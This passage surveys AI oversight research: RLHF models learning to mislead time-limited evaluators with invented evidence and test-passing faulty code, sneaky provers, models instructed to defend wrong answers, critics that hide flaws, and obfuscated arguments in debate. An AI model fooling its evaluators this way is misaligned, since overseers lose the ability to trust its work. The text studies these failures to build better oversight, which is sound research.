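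Hiding the model's answer might not solve this problem, because evaluators can often guess it. A person deciding whether a model is honest can assume that its answer would be yes, and may be inclined to trust that answer because the model has been right about so much else.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Nobody had trained the assistants in these studies to persuade the particular people questioning them. RLHF comes closer to that kind of training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested its effect by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to QuALITY questions or its solutions to programming problems.

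After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but it was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. Without being asked to deceive anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to run. The leap-year program would also pass if evaluators tested only recent years.

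The evaluators worked under time limits, and with a whole day they might have caught many of these mistakes. But developers need too many judgments to take that long over each, and on hard tasks even a long review can be too short. A critic may help, unless its training also rewards it for whatever convinces the same evaluators.

### Training a model to be checkable

One proposed remedy, called a *prover-verifier game*, is to train a strong model (the prover) to write solutions that a smaller, weaker model (the verifier) can check. The verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

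They trained the verifier on solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it rated as convincing. Next, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including those that had fooled it, and repeated the cycle. Over time the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could tell apart from the sneaky ones.

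The training also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check, although people took no part in it. As training went on, evaluators with limited time became more accurate at judging these solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

But training for checkability limited the gain in accuracy. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as the model trained for correct answers alone, and a developer competing on performance might not accept that. The method also needed problems with known answers to train the verifier. Where people can't supply those, they may train the verifier on their own mistakes.

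Success on school mathematics also doesn't show that a strong model could make a much harder solution easy to check. Recchia and colleagues point out that if people struggle more to judge solutions as problems get harder, researchers will need to know whether the helpful prover has also begun to use misleading arguments. Datasets that record the exact error in each flawed solution would help them find out.

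### Checks with a known chance of exposing a mistake

Another approach is to base the person's approval on specific checks rather than on how convincing the model is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea from complexity theory, where a checker with limited resources questions a prover that may be dishonest and far more powerful. In the paper, the checker is a person, who may also make mistakes.

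Their main example is a conference schedule. An AI system claims that it has no conflicts, and the organiser lists every requirement that the schedule must meet, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. In each round the organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. One failure is enough to reject the schedule. If there are J requirements, and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with a conflict passes any one check with probability at most

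1 − c/J.

This holds no matter how persuasively the system argues, because the organiser chooses the requirement and has the records.

The guarantee can require many checks. Zhang and colleagues consider 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time. A schedule with one conflict could then pass each check with probability 0.991. To reduce the chance of accepting it to 5%, the organiser would need 332 passed checks, the smallest n for which 0.991ⁿ is below 0.05. After 20 checks, the chance could still be 83%. Going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks, but this organiser would still miss a single conflict 10% of the time.

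Extra checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake. If every slip led to a rejection, a schedule with no conflicts would pass all 20 checks only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Making each check easier, for example by displaying the two entries side by side, may therefore be more useful than adding checks.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on people. They examined conversations in which one model questioned another, but without the random checks that provide the guarantee. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases.

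Those results are encouraging, but Haiku did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of harder questions. This time Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

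### The flaw the critic leaves out

Suppose the reviewer of the leap-year program accepts the critic's point about 1900 and changes the program to exclude every year divisible by 100. The program now fails for 2000. If the critic raises no further objection, the reviewer has no new reason to look for a problem, and may be more confident because the program has passed a review.

A critic may say nothing about a flaw because it has not noticed it, or because it has relevant knowledge that it leaves out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong, and concluded that even large models might know of flaws that they could not or did not describe. A critic's silence is even weaker evidence that an answer is sound if the critic is a copy of the model that wrote it.

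Training can make these omissions worse. If a critic is rewarded only when people confirm the flaws it reports, it gets no reward for reporting a real flaw that they can't understand, and may lose reward if they mistake it for a false alarm. It could therefore learn to report only flaws that are easy to confirm.

Researchers can estimate how much a critic misses by planting flaws in the work it reviews, as Leike suggested. If the critic finds 18 out of 20 planted flaws, it probably finds most other flaws of the same kind. But researchers learn little from this test about how well the critic finds kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant, and a deceptive critic that could recognise planted flaws might report those and ignore the rest. Random checks don't rely on the critic to choose where to look, but they work only when someone can list every requirement.

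Even when a critic reports a serious flaw, the person may be unable to confirm it. In Leike's example of a large code base, proving a bug exists might require a test so complicated that the reviewer needs another assistant to check the test.

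## Amplification: splitting a hard judgment into parts people can handle

A reviewer may need a second assistant to check the first one's test, and a third to check the second's. Amplification turns this repeated delegation into a training method. A person answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to AI assistants, and their combined answer is used to train a stronger assistant, which can help with harder questions. The person only has to choose the subquestions and combine the replies, rather than judge a long, difficult answer all at once.

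### How the training works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described the method for a person, H, and a series of assistants. If A(n) is the assistant after n rounds of training, the next round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of A(n) answers it. H asks more subquestions in the same way, then answers the original question.
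3. After many such questions, the developer trains A(n+1) to give directly the answers that H and the copies of A(n) reached together.
4. H starts again with copies of A(n+1).

Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H might ask copies of the assistant which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. An early assistant might only estimate the cost of one similar project, while a later one could compare the total costs of both designs in a single step. H still decides how much damage to the landscape a faster journey is worth, so H's values enter the training whenever H combines the answers. The next assistant can improve even if H splits the question inefficiently, as long as H and several copies do even slightly better together than one copy does alone.

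Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five artificial problems. One was equivalent to repeating the same shuffle of 64 cards and asking where a particular card ends up. H can look up what one shuffle does. To find the card's position after 13 shuffles, H asks the assistant where it goes after six, asks where a card in that position goes after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. With an assistant that can handle up to k shuffles, H can therefore handle up to 2k + 1. Starting from one shuffle, successive rounds reach 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

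The assistants learned to solve all five problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question. However, a short program, not a person, played H, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people could split up interesting real-world problems.

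The assistant also learns only the team's answers, not how the team reached them. H can explain how the team compared the transit designs, but A(n+1) may have reached the same conclusion another way.

### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano called an idealised version of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This amounts to an unlimited tree of copies of the person, each of whom can pass subquestions to further copies. If training were perfect, A(n) would match a tree with n levels, and the assistants would approach HCH as n grows. The questions have to get easier further down the tree, because if everyone passes on the same question, it never gets answered.

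HCH helps separate two possible failures. A trained assistant may imitate the team poorly, since exact imitation is difficult. But even a perfect tree of people might give bad answers if some problems can't be split into parts that a person can handle.

Nobody knows how capable such a tree would be. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that people who knew no calculus could get roughly as far as general relativity with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and a day for each person to think, but added that most people were less optimistic. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, and their days of work would add up to three million years.

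### How errors accumulate

A large tree gives people many chances to make a mistake. Suppose each person asks five subquestions and the splitting continues for four levels, which leaves 5⁴ = 625 questions at the bottom. If each answer there has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and any error spoils the result, the probability that the result survives is

0.995⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.04.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because some errors don't affect the final answer. A poor estimate of maintenance costs might not change which transit design is best. But it also ignores the 156 people higher up, who may ask the wrong subquestions or combine good answers badly.

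Redundancy can repair mistakes that people make independently. If three copies answer each bottom question and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 0.5% to about 0.0075%, and all 625 answers are right about 95% of the time.

The vote itself has to be reliable too. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for computers built from faulty parts. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability a, and the part that takes the majority fails with probability ε, William Evans and Leonard Schulman (2003) give the probability of a wrong output as

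(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

When ε, the error rate of the vote-counting step, is one sixth or more, voting raises the error rate for any individual error rate a below one half. In a tree of people, a computer can count yes-or-no answers with almost no risk of error. But if the answers are three paragraphs about a transit system, someone has to decide which of them agree. If that person errs 0.5% of the time, and each answer is also wrong 0.5% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 0.51%, so the extra copies don't reduce the error.

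Voting also fails when the same thing misleads every copy. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined an argument clever enough to persuade him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of him saw it, all ten would turn to sabotage. He hoped to prevent this by splitting questions so finely that nobody saw enough of such an argument to be persuaded.

For this he needed a measure of how complex a question is. He proposed

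k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up when a well-meaning person picks questions at random, sometimes by taking a subquestion of another random question. "When did this happen?" comes up while answering countless other questions, so its complexity is low. A long and carefully constructed manipulation would almost never come up by chance. If people can split every complex question into simpler ones, and the simplest questions are all harmless, then the group should be harder to mislead than any of its members.

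Christiano estimated that ten people could generate about two million questions a year to test this. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include no successful attack on a careful person, but not assuming the same about 10³⁰ questions.

If questions are split this finely, the group loses some of its skills. A fluent speaker of French can translate a sentence after reading all of it, but may not know how they do it. If several people each see only a few words, the translation gets worse, and with enough splitting the group can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano credited this example to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Christiano was willing to accept the loss if the group could still learn whatever it needed from evidence, including from human experts.

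### Could people who know only algebra invent a new algorithm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people working in relays could make up for understanding that none of them had. He imagined people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and are then replaced. He asked whether any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

This is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its error, f(θ). The gradient, ∇f(θ), gives the slope of the error in every direction, and a table of second derivatives called the Hessian describes how the slopes change. Knowing how they change helps in choosing a good step, but for a network with a million parameters the table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing it out. They need only its product with a chosen direction v, which is approximately

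(∇f(θ + δv) − ∇f(θ)) / δ

for a small number δ. Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design.

A worker who knows algebra could follow written instructions to calculate both gradients and subtract one from the other without knowing why anyone would want the result. Yudkowsky therefore expected that either the relay would never invent the method, or the workers would be carrying out a program that none of them understood.

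In the second case, the workers' good intentions wouldn't make the system safe, because they couldn't tell whether it was using the method to help or to harm. Yudkowsky compared them to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read. Following the rules may produce a meal order in perfect Chinese, but the man has no way to make it an order for food he likes.

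Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. But he thought specific optimisation pressures make systems dangerous, and he hoped to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that amplification could never do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected that to be enough, even with people who each had little time. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up, and he wanted to settle it by experiment, though inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI systems of 2018.

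One commenter on the exchange thought that large teams of scientists working for a week each could plausibly replicate any human intellectual progress, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match what one scientist does in a week. In a week, a scientist can catch up on what others have found and still have time to add to it. Another commenter replied that nobody has to hold a whole theory in mind, because different people can each keep track of one constraint on it.

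In mathematics, a procedure that nobody understands as a whole can be harmless, as with the 1.2-million-line proof about Erdős's conjecture, because valid steps from true statements always lead to true statements. No similar rule applies to transit systems or neural networks, where a series of well-meant steps may still lead to a harmful design. Yudkowsky's objection to amplification is therefore much stronger for plans and designs than for proofs.

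In 2018 one commenter was optimistic that people could learn to split up problems like this one while still understanding their own parts, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, the commenter said the demonstrations had not appeared and progress had been much slower than hoped.

### Reasoning that works but that no team can follow

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asked more generally whether a large enough team of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but people fundamentally can't understand them.

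He gave an example of the problem this could cause in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up much of what the system could do for them.

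Ideally, the overseers would know everything relevant that the AI system knows. Christiano expressed this as *epistemic dominance*, the relation in which one system's beliefs are trusted over another's even when both sets of beliefs are known. In symbols, system 1 dominates system 2 if

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. E1 and E2 stand for the beliefs of the two systems, so E1[X] is system 1's estimate of X. E stands for the beliefs of an observer comparing them. Φ(E1, E2) is any simply stated fact about the two systems' beliefs, such as that system 1 puts the chance of rain at 70% and system 2 puts it at 20%. The vertical bar means "given".

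The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning this fact, and the right side is what the observer expects system 1's estimate to be. Dominance requires the two to be equal for every X and every such fact, so in the example the observer must put the chance of rain at 70% after hearing both forecasts. An observer who would settle on 50% thinks system 2's forecast contains information missing from system 1's.

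Learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate, so it would be too strict to require that system 1 be more accurate than system 2 about everything. For example, if someone draws the queen of spades and reveals only that the card is black, a listener will raise the probability that it is a club from a quarter to a half, although it is a spade.

Christiano's definition has the drawback that it depends on the observer. If the observer knows a fact that system 1 doesn't, system 1 fails the test, even if the fact has nothing to do with the AI system. He hoped that someone would find a better definition.

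He called a team *universal* if it could dominate any computation when given only slightly more resources than the computation uses. If an AI designed a computer with a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take control, a universal team overseeing the AI would know about the weakness.

Christiano considered how a team might keep up with programs that a developer finds by searching for whatever best predicts known answers. Suppose one of these programs predicts poker players' behavior by deducing it from the rules of the game and the observation that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies. The team can follow each deduction, see that these assumptions explain the program's past success, and accept its other conclusions.

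Other programs would be harder to follow. If a program simulates every atom in a room, the team must identify the atoms that make up Bob before it can learn anything about him from the simulation. Christiano also invented a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one with the largest log determinant and reads its forecast from one corner.

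A team could see from past results that the forecasts were good. But the rest of the table might contain much more information about the world, and the team would have to work out what each row referred to before they could use it. There might be no argument people could understand for why the method works. Christiano thought a reasoner that was sophisticated enough could probably still learn to read the table, but he called this speculative.

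### What it would cost to understand Ramanujan

Alex Zhu applied the idea to mathematics in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Suppose an AI system proved theorems the way Ramanujan did, with answers coming to mind as the continued fraction for the house-number puzzle did. To epistemically dominate the system, a team would have to know everything the system's intuitions implied. Zhu doubted that a team writing out explicit steps could replicate those intuitions, because he knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

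Dai guessed that the team would have to reverse-engineer the system, work out why it succeeded and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but questioned how quickly the team could do it. The team might first need a new theory, for example of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If a system ran for a million steps and the effort to understand it grew with the square of that number, the team would need a trillion steps, but a universal team is allowed only slightly more resources than the system it oversees.

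Someone else in the discussion suggested a less demanding rule, under which the team would reject anything it could not understand within a fixed multiple of the system's running time. That would limit how long the team spent, but the team would have to reject the particle accelerator if the argument for it took too long to understand.

Christiano answered that a team may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the system's claims keep turning out to have proofs, the team can reasonably trust the next one. The problem arises when the same intuition also supports claims the team can't check. Hardy faced a similar problem with Ramanujan, whose success with sums and integrals did not carry over to primes.

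A perfect record can't show whether the system always tells the truth or does so only when someone can check, because either kind of system would produce the same record. If the team starts out thinking the system is nine times as likely to be the first kind as the second, it will still be 90% confident in the system after ten successful checks or ten thousand. Dai worried about a method that relied on many such judgments. If seven systems are each independently 90% likely to be truthful, the chance that all seven are truthful is only about 48%.

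Christiano replied that a system that happened to be right only about the claims people checked would probably not cause a catastrophe. He was much more concerned about a system that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. Its answers would give no warning, so the team would have to know what was going on inside it.

Even then, Christiano did not think the team had to understand every part of the system, only the facts it had learned. He compared this to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Choosing a good line by hand is much more work than letting a computer fit it, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks. Understanding only what the system has learned is therefore less work than fully reverse-engineering it, though it is unclear how much less for a system like Ramanujan.

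### Experiments with people and language models

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the non-profit research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when nobody saw all of it. Its researchers prepared short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review.

This was enough to expose some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. If people misjudge one step in ten, they will judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 59% of the time. Ought thought that larger trees, more varied evidence and different instructions might improve the results.

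OpenAI used decomposition to train a model on a task that would have taken people too long to judge directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, working on one short piece at a time so that they did not have to read the book.

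The researchers asked people who had read the books to rate the summaries out of seven. About 5% of the model's summaries received a six, which was roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% received a five. Many of the others were closer to a list of events than a coherent account. Splitting the book probably contributed to this. In a detective novel, the summary of the second chapter may leave out an unlocked window because its importance only becomes clear in the last chapter.

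Later models could read whole books at once, so developers no longer needed this method to summarize them. The experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that people can train a model on a large task by judging only small parts of it, although those judges could not have noticed that the window was missing.

In 2025 a system called MAKER used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, without an error, by splitting it into single moves. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would have essentially no chance of finishing. MAKER asked for each move separately, collected several independent answers, and chose among them by vote.

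*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* explains when this approach should work more generally. Each check must be more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, and the checks must not all fail on the same questions. The second condition is harder for language models to meet, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The Towers of Hanoi also has a known solution that can be written as a simple rule, which MAKER's designers gave the models. The result is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long procedure free of errors, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because none of the models had to discover the procedure or work out how to divide it.

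## Debate: how two opposed experts could inform a weaker judge

Amplification relies on a person to think of useful subquestions. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to look for the subquestion that would expose the other's mistake.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person then decides which debater gave the most useful true information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the developer trains both to win. The debaters can be copies of one model, so that neither is much stronger than the other. Once trained, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

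Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person has to assess each point but doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution. The debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out most of what matters to the choice, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. Under the rules, a debater who switches to a new answer halfway through should lose.

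Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Experiments are needed to test whether this is true of human judges, but some simple cases show how it could be.

### Finding one false step among 1,024

Take the repeated card shuffle that Christiano and colleagues used to test amplification. The judge can look up what one shuffle does but has no time to look up 1,024 in a row. Alice claims that a card starting in position 5 will be in position 40 after 1,024 shuffles. Bob knows this is false.

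Alice must first state where the card is after 512 shuffles. Suppose she answers position 17. She has now made two smaller claims: that 512 shuffles take a card from position 5 to position 17, and that 512 more take it from 17 to 40. If both were true, her original claim would be true as well, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice must state the card's position halfway through that stretch. Each round halves the number of shuffles in dispute:

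1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds they disagree about a single shuffle. The judge looks up that shuffle and finds that Alice was wrong. If her original claim had been true, she could have given the true position in every round, and the last step would have been correct whichever halves Bob picked. A dispute about a million shuffles would take twenty rounds.

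*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar debate about software might go. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a code library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

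### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues expressed the power of debate in terms of complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can check statements in polynomial time, and q the question. With a single expert, the judge can confirm any answer for which a convincing statement x exists, which covers the problems in NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y from Bob:

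∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Longer debates add more alternating terms. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can run for a very long time with little memory because it can erase and reuse that memory. With 60 binary digits, for example, it can count past 10¹⁸. It can solve the courier's parcel problem by trying the loadings one at a time and erasing each before the next. If no equal loading exists, the same search will show this, even though the claim may have no short certificate. PSPACE also includes working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe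 PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved that it is even larger than P.

In theory, amplification can also solve every problem in PSPACE, using a tree of subquestions with polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues thought debate would have an advantage when there are very many possible subquestions. For example, if a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of 1,024 in two statements, because the second debater wins by naming a better destination whenever the first hasn't named the best. A tree of pairwise comparisons would need ten levels.

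### What the result assumes

The theorem applies to optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power. Real training would produce debaters that are only fairly good, and it might not converge. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so the first to start lying again wins.

The theorem also assumes that the judge can reliably judge small steps, even ones with unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof in category theory. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these words can still see that the free functor must be unique. But Irving and colleagues asked whether people are good at such inferences, and the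 students who misjudged the "roses are flowers" argument give some reason to doubt that they are.

The last step must also depend on something that the judge can inspect and neither debater can fake. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. Chance also causes a problem when it affects many steps. Suppose Alice simulates 1,024 coin flips and reports heads every time. Each flip is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false one, but the whole sequence is almost impossible. The halving method therefore works only when each step has one correct outcome.

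### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the card debate because he can work out which half is false. Even a very capable debater can't always do this. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. She divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,024 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. But nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor numbers of this size, so neither debater knows which part contains the factor.

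If Bob picks a part at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false claim. Even if he finds it, Alice can divide that part into 1,024 smaller ones, and he has to guess again. An honest Alice whose number really is prime could make the same 1,024 claims, and Bob wouldn't find a factor then either. When Bob finds no error, a judge who sides with Alice will usually accept her false claims, while one who sides with Bob will reject her true ones.

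*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how a debater on the wrong side can build a long, complicated argument that the other debater can't rebut simply. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments, which suggests that training could produce it too.

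With the 600-digit number, Bob could instead explain the fast test to the judge. He wouldn't have that option if his only reason for doubting Alice were an intuition the judge couldn't check. The theorem about PSPACE is still correct, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factor, but it offers little reassurance about debaters with limited computing power.

### Writing the whole argument out

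*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially more. The protocols also work for AI systems that behave randomly.

They rely on *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out every step of an argument and the other points to a single mistake for the judge to check. This prevents obfuscation because each step is simple enough for the judge to check, so an honest debater can go through them and find the false one. Alice could no longer claim that whole ranges contain no factor, and would have to give a complete argument, such as one of the short proofs that exist for every prime number.

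The drawback is that someone has to write the complete argument. For a large program, the author would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If an argument splits each claim into 99 subclaims and does this five times, the lowest level contains 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims. The debaters would have to write out all of them, even though the judge needs to check only one. The 2018 method was attractive because it let debaters skip almost all of this writing.

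### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, gives the debaters different jobs, which makes it possible to skip most of the argument again. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's figure is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

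When Alice claims that the 600-digit number is prime, Bob can give each of her 1,024 subclaims a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Those probabilities imply one false subclaim on average, so they don't support her conclusion. To win, Alice would have to find a probability that is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

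However, an honest Alice can lose in the same way. If the number really is prime, all 1,024 subclaims are certain and Bob's figures are too low, but only by a tenth of a percentage point each. The protocol can't rely on such small differences, so it rejects her argument even though her conclusion is true. To win, she needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion would still hold if the probabilities of its subclaims changed slightly. For example, a programmer might provide many overlapping tests so that the evidence is still strong if any one test is doubtful. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol will reject the claim, but instability does not help a dishonest prover win.

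The protocol also gives weaker guarantees than earlier protocols. It ensures that Bob defeats a dishonest Alice on average over many questions, not on each one. It describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, so he may need a new one whenever she changes hers.

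The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and a version dated July 2026 uses a corrected definition.

### Checking claims at random

Two of those three researchers led the work on a simpler protocol, published in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Alice must state whether each of her subclaims is true. Bob may then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to these answers, in which case she loses, or pick one of the answers at random to examine further.

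Suppose a research question turns on what most of 99 published studies found. Alice says that 66 of them support her. If fewer than half do, the true number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the studies, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking one she is wrong about. After ten independent picks, he has about a 95% chance of having found one. If Alice instead says that only 50 studies support her, a single error could change the result. Bob might then have to examine all 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

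Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from complexity theory called *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. Suppose Bob picks answer i with probability p(i), and chooses these probabilities to make his lowest chance of hitting any sensitive block as high as possible. Then

1/ρ = the largest achievable value of the smallest sum of p(i) over a sensitive block.

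For the 66 studies, ρ is 66/17, or about 4. For the claim that none of 1,024 ranges contains a factor, each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 1,024.

If an argument has d levels and Alice's original claim is false, one debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing her. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. At that minimum, the developer would have to run about 3,070 debates, each ending in a human judgment, for a 95% chance of exposing her. This is a lot of work, but much less than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 branches at each split.

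In return, the guarantees hold for every individual question. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they did not train any models.

They also proved that no other protocol can do much better without using more information about how people reach their judgments. In the five-level example, if ρ is 4 at every split, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 922 human judgments. This limit applies to methods that rely only on people's answers to questions. Ordinary computations can be checked in ways that avoid this limit. In an *interactive proof*, a checker uses random choices to question a single untrusted prover, and can settle any problem in PSPACE. But those methods exploit the details of the computation being checked, and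 Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could describe human judgment in the same way.

Debate helps least with arguments in which every step must hold. These include long proofs and many claims about safety, such as the claim that a program has no security flaws. A debater who can't locate the flaw in such an argument does no better than someone checking steps at random.

### How much a judge has to read

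In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published much lower estimates of the judge's workload in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They asked how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly, assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a circuit of 1,024 gates computes the answer to a question, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she is lying, either the final output doesn't match her claim or some gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to the problem. The judge reads the ten bits that identify the gate and Alice's values for its two inputs and its output, 13 bits in total. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where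 n is the length of the input, are essentially those in PSPACE.

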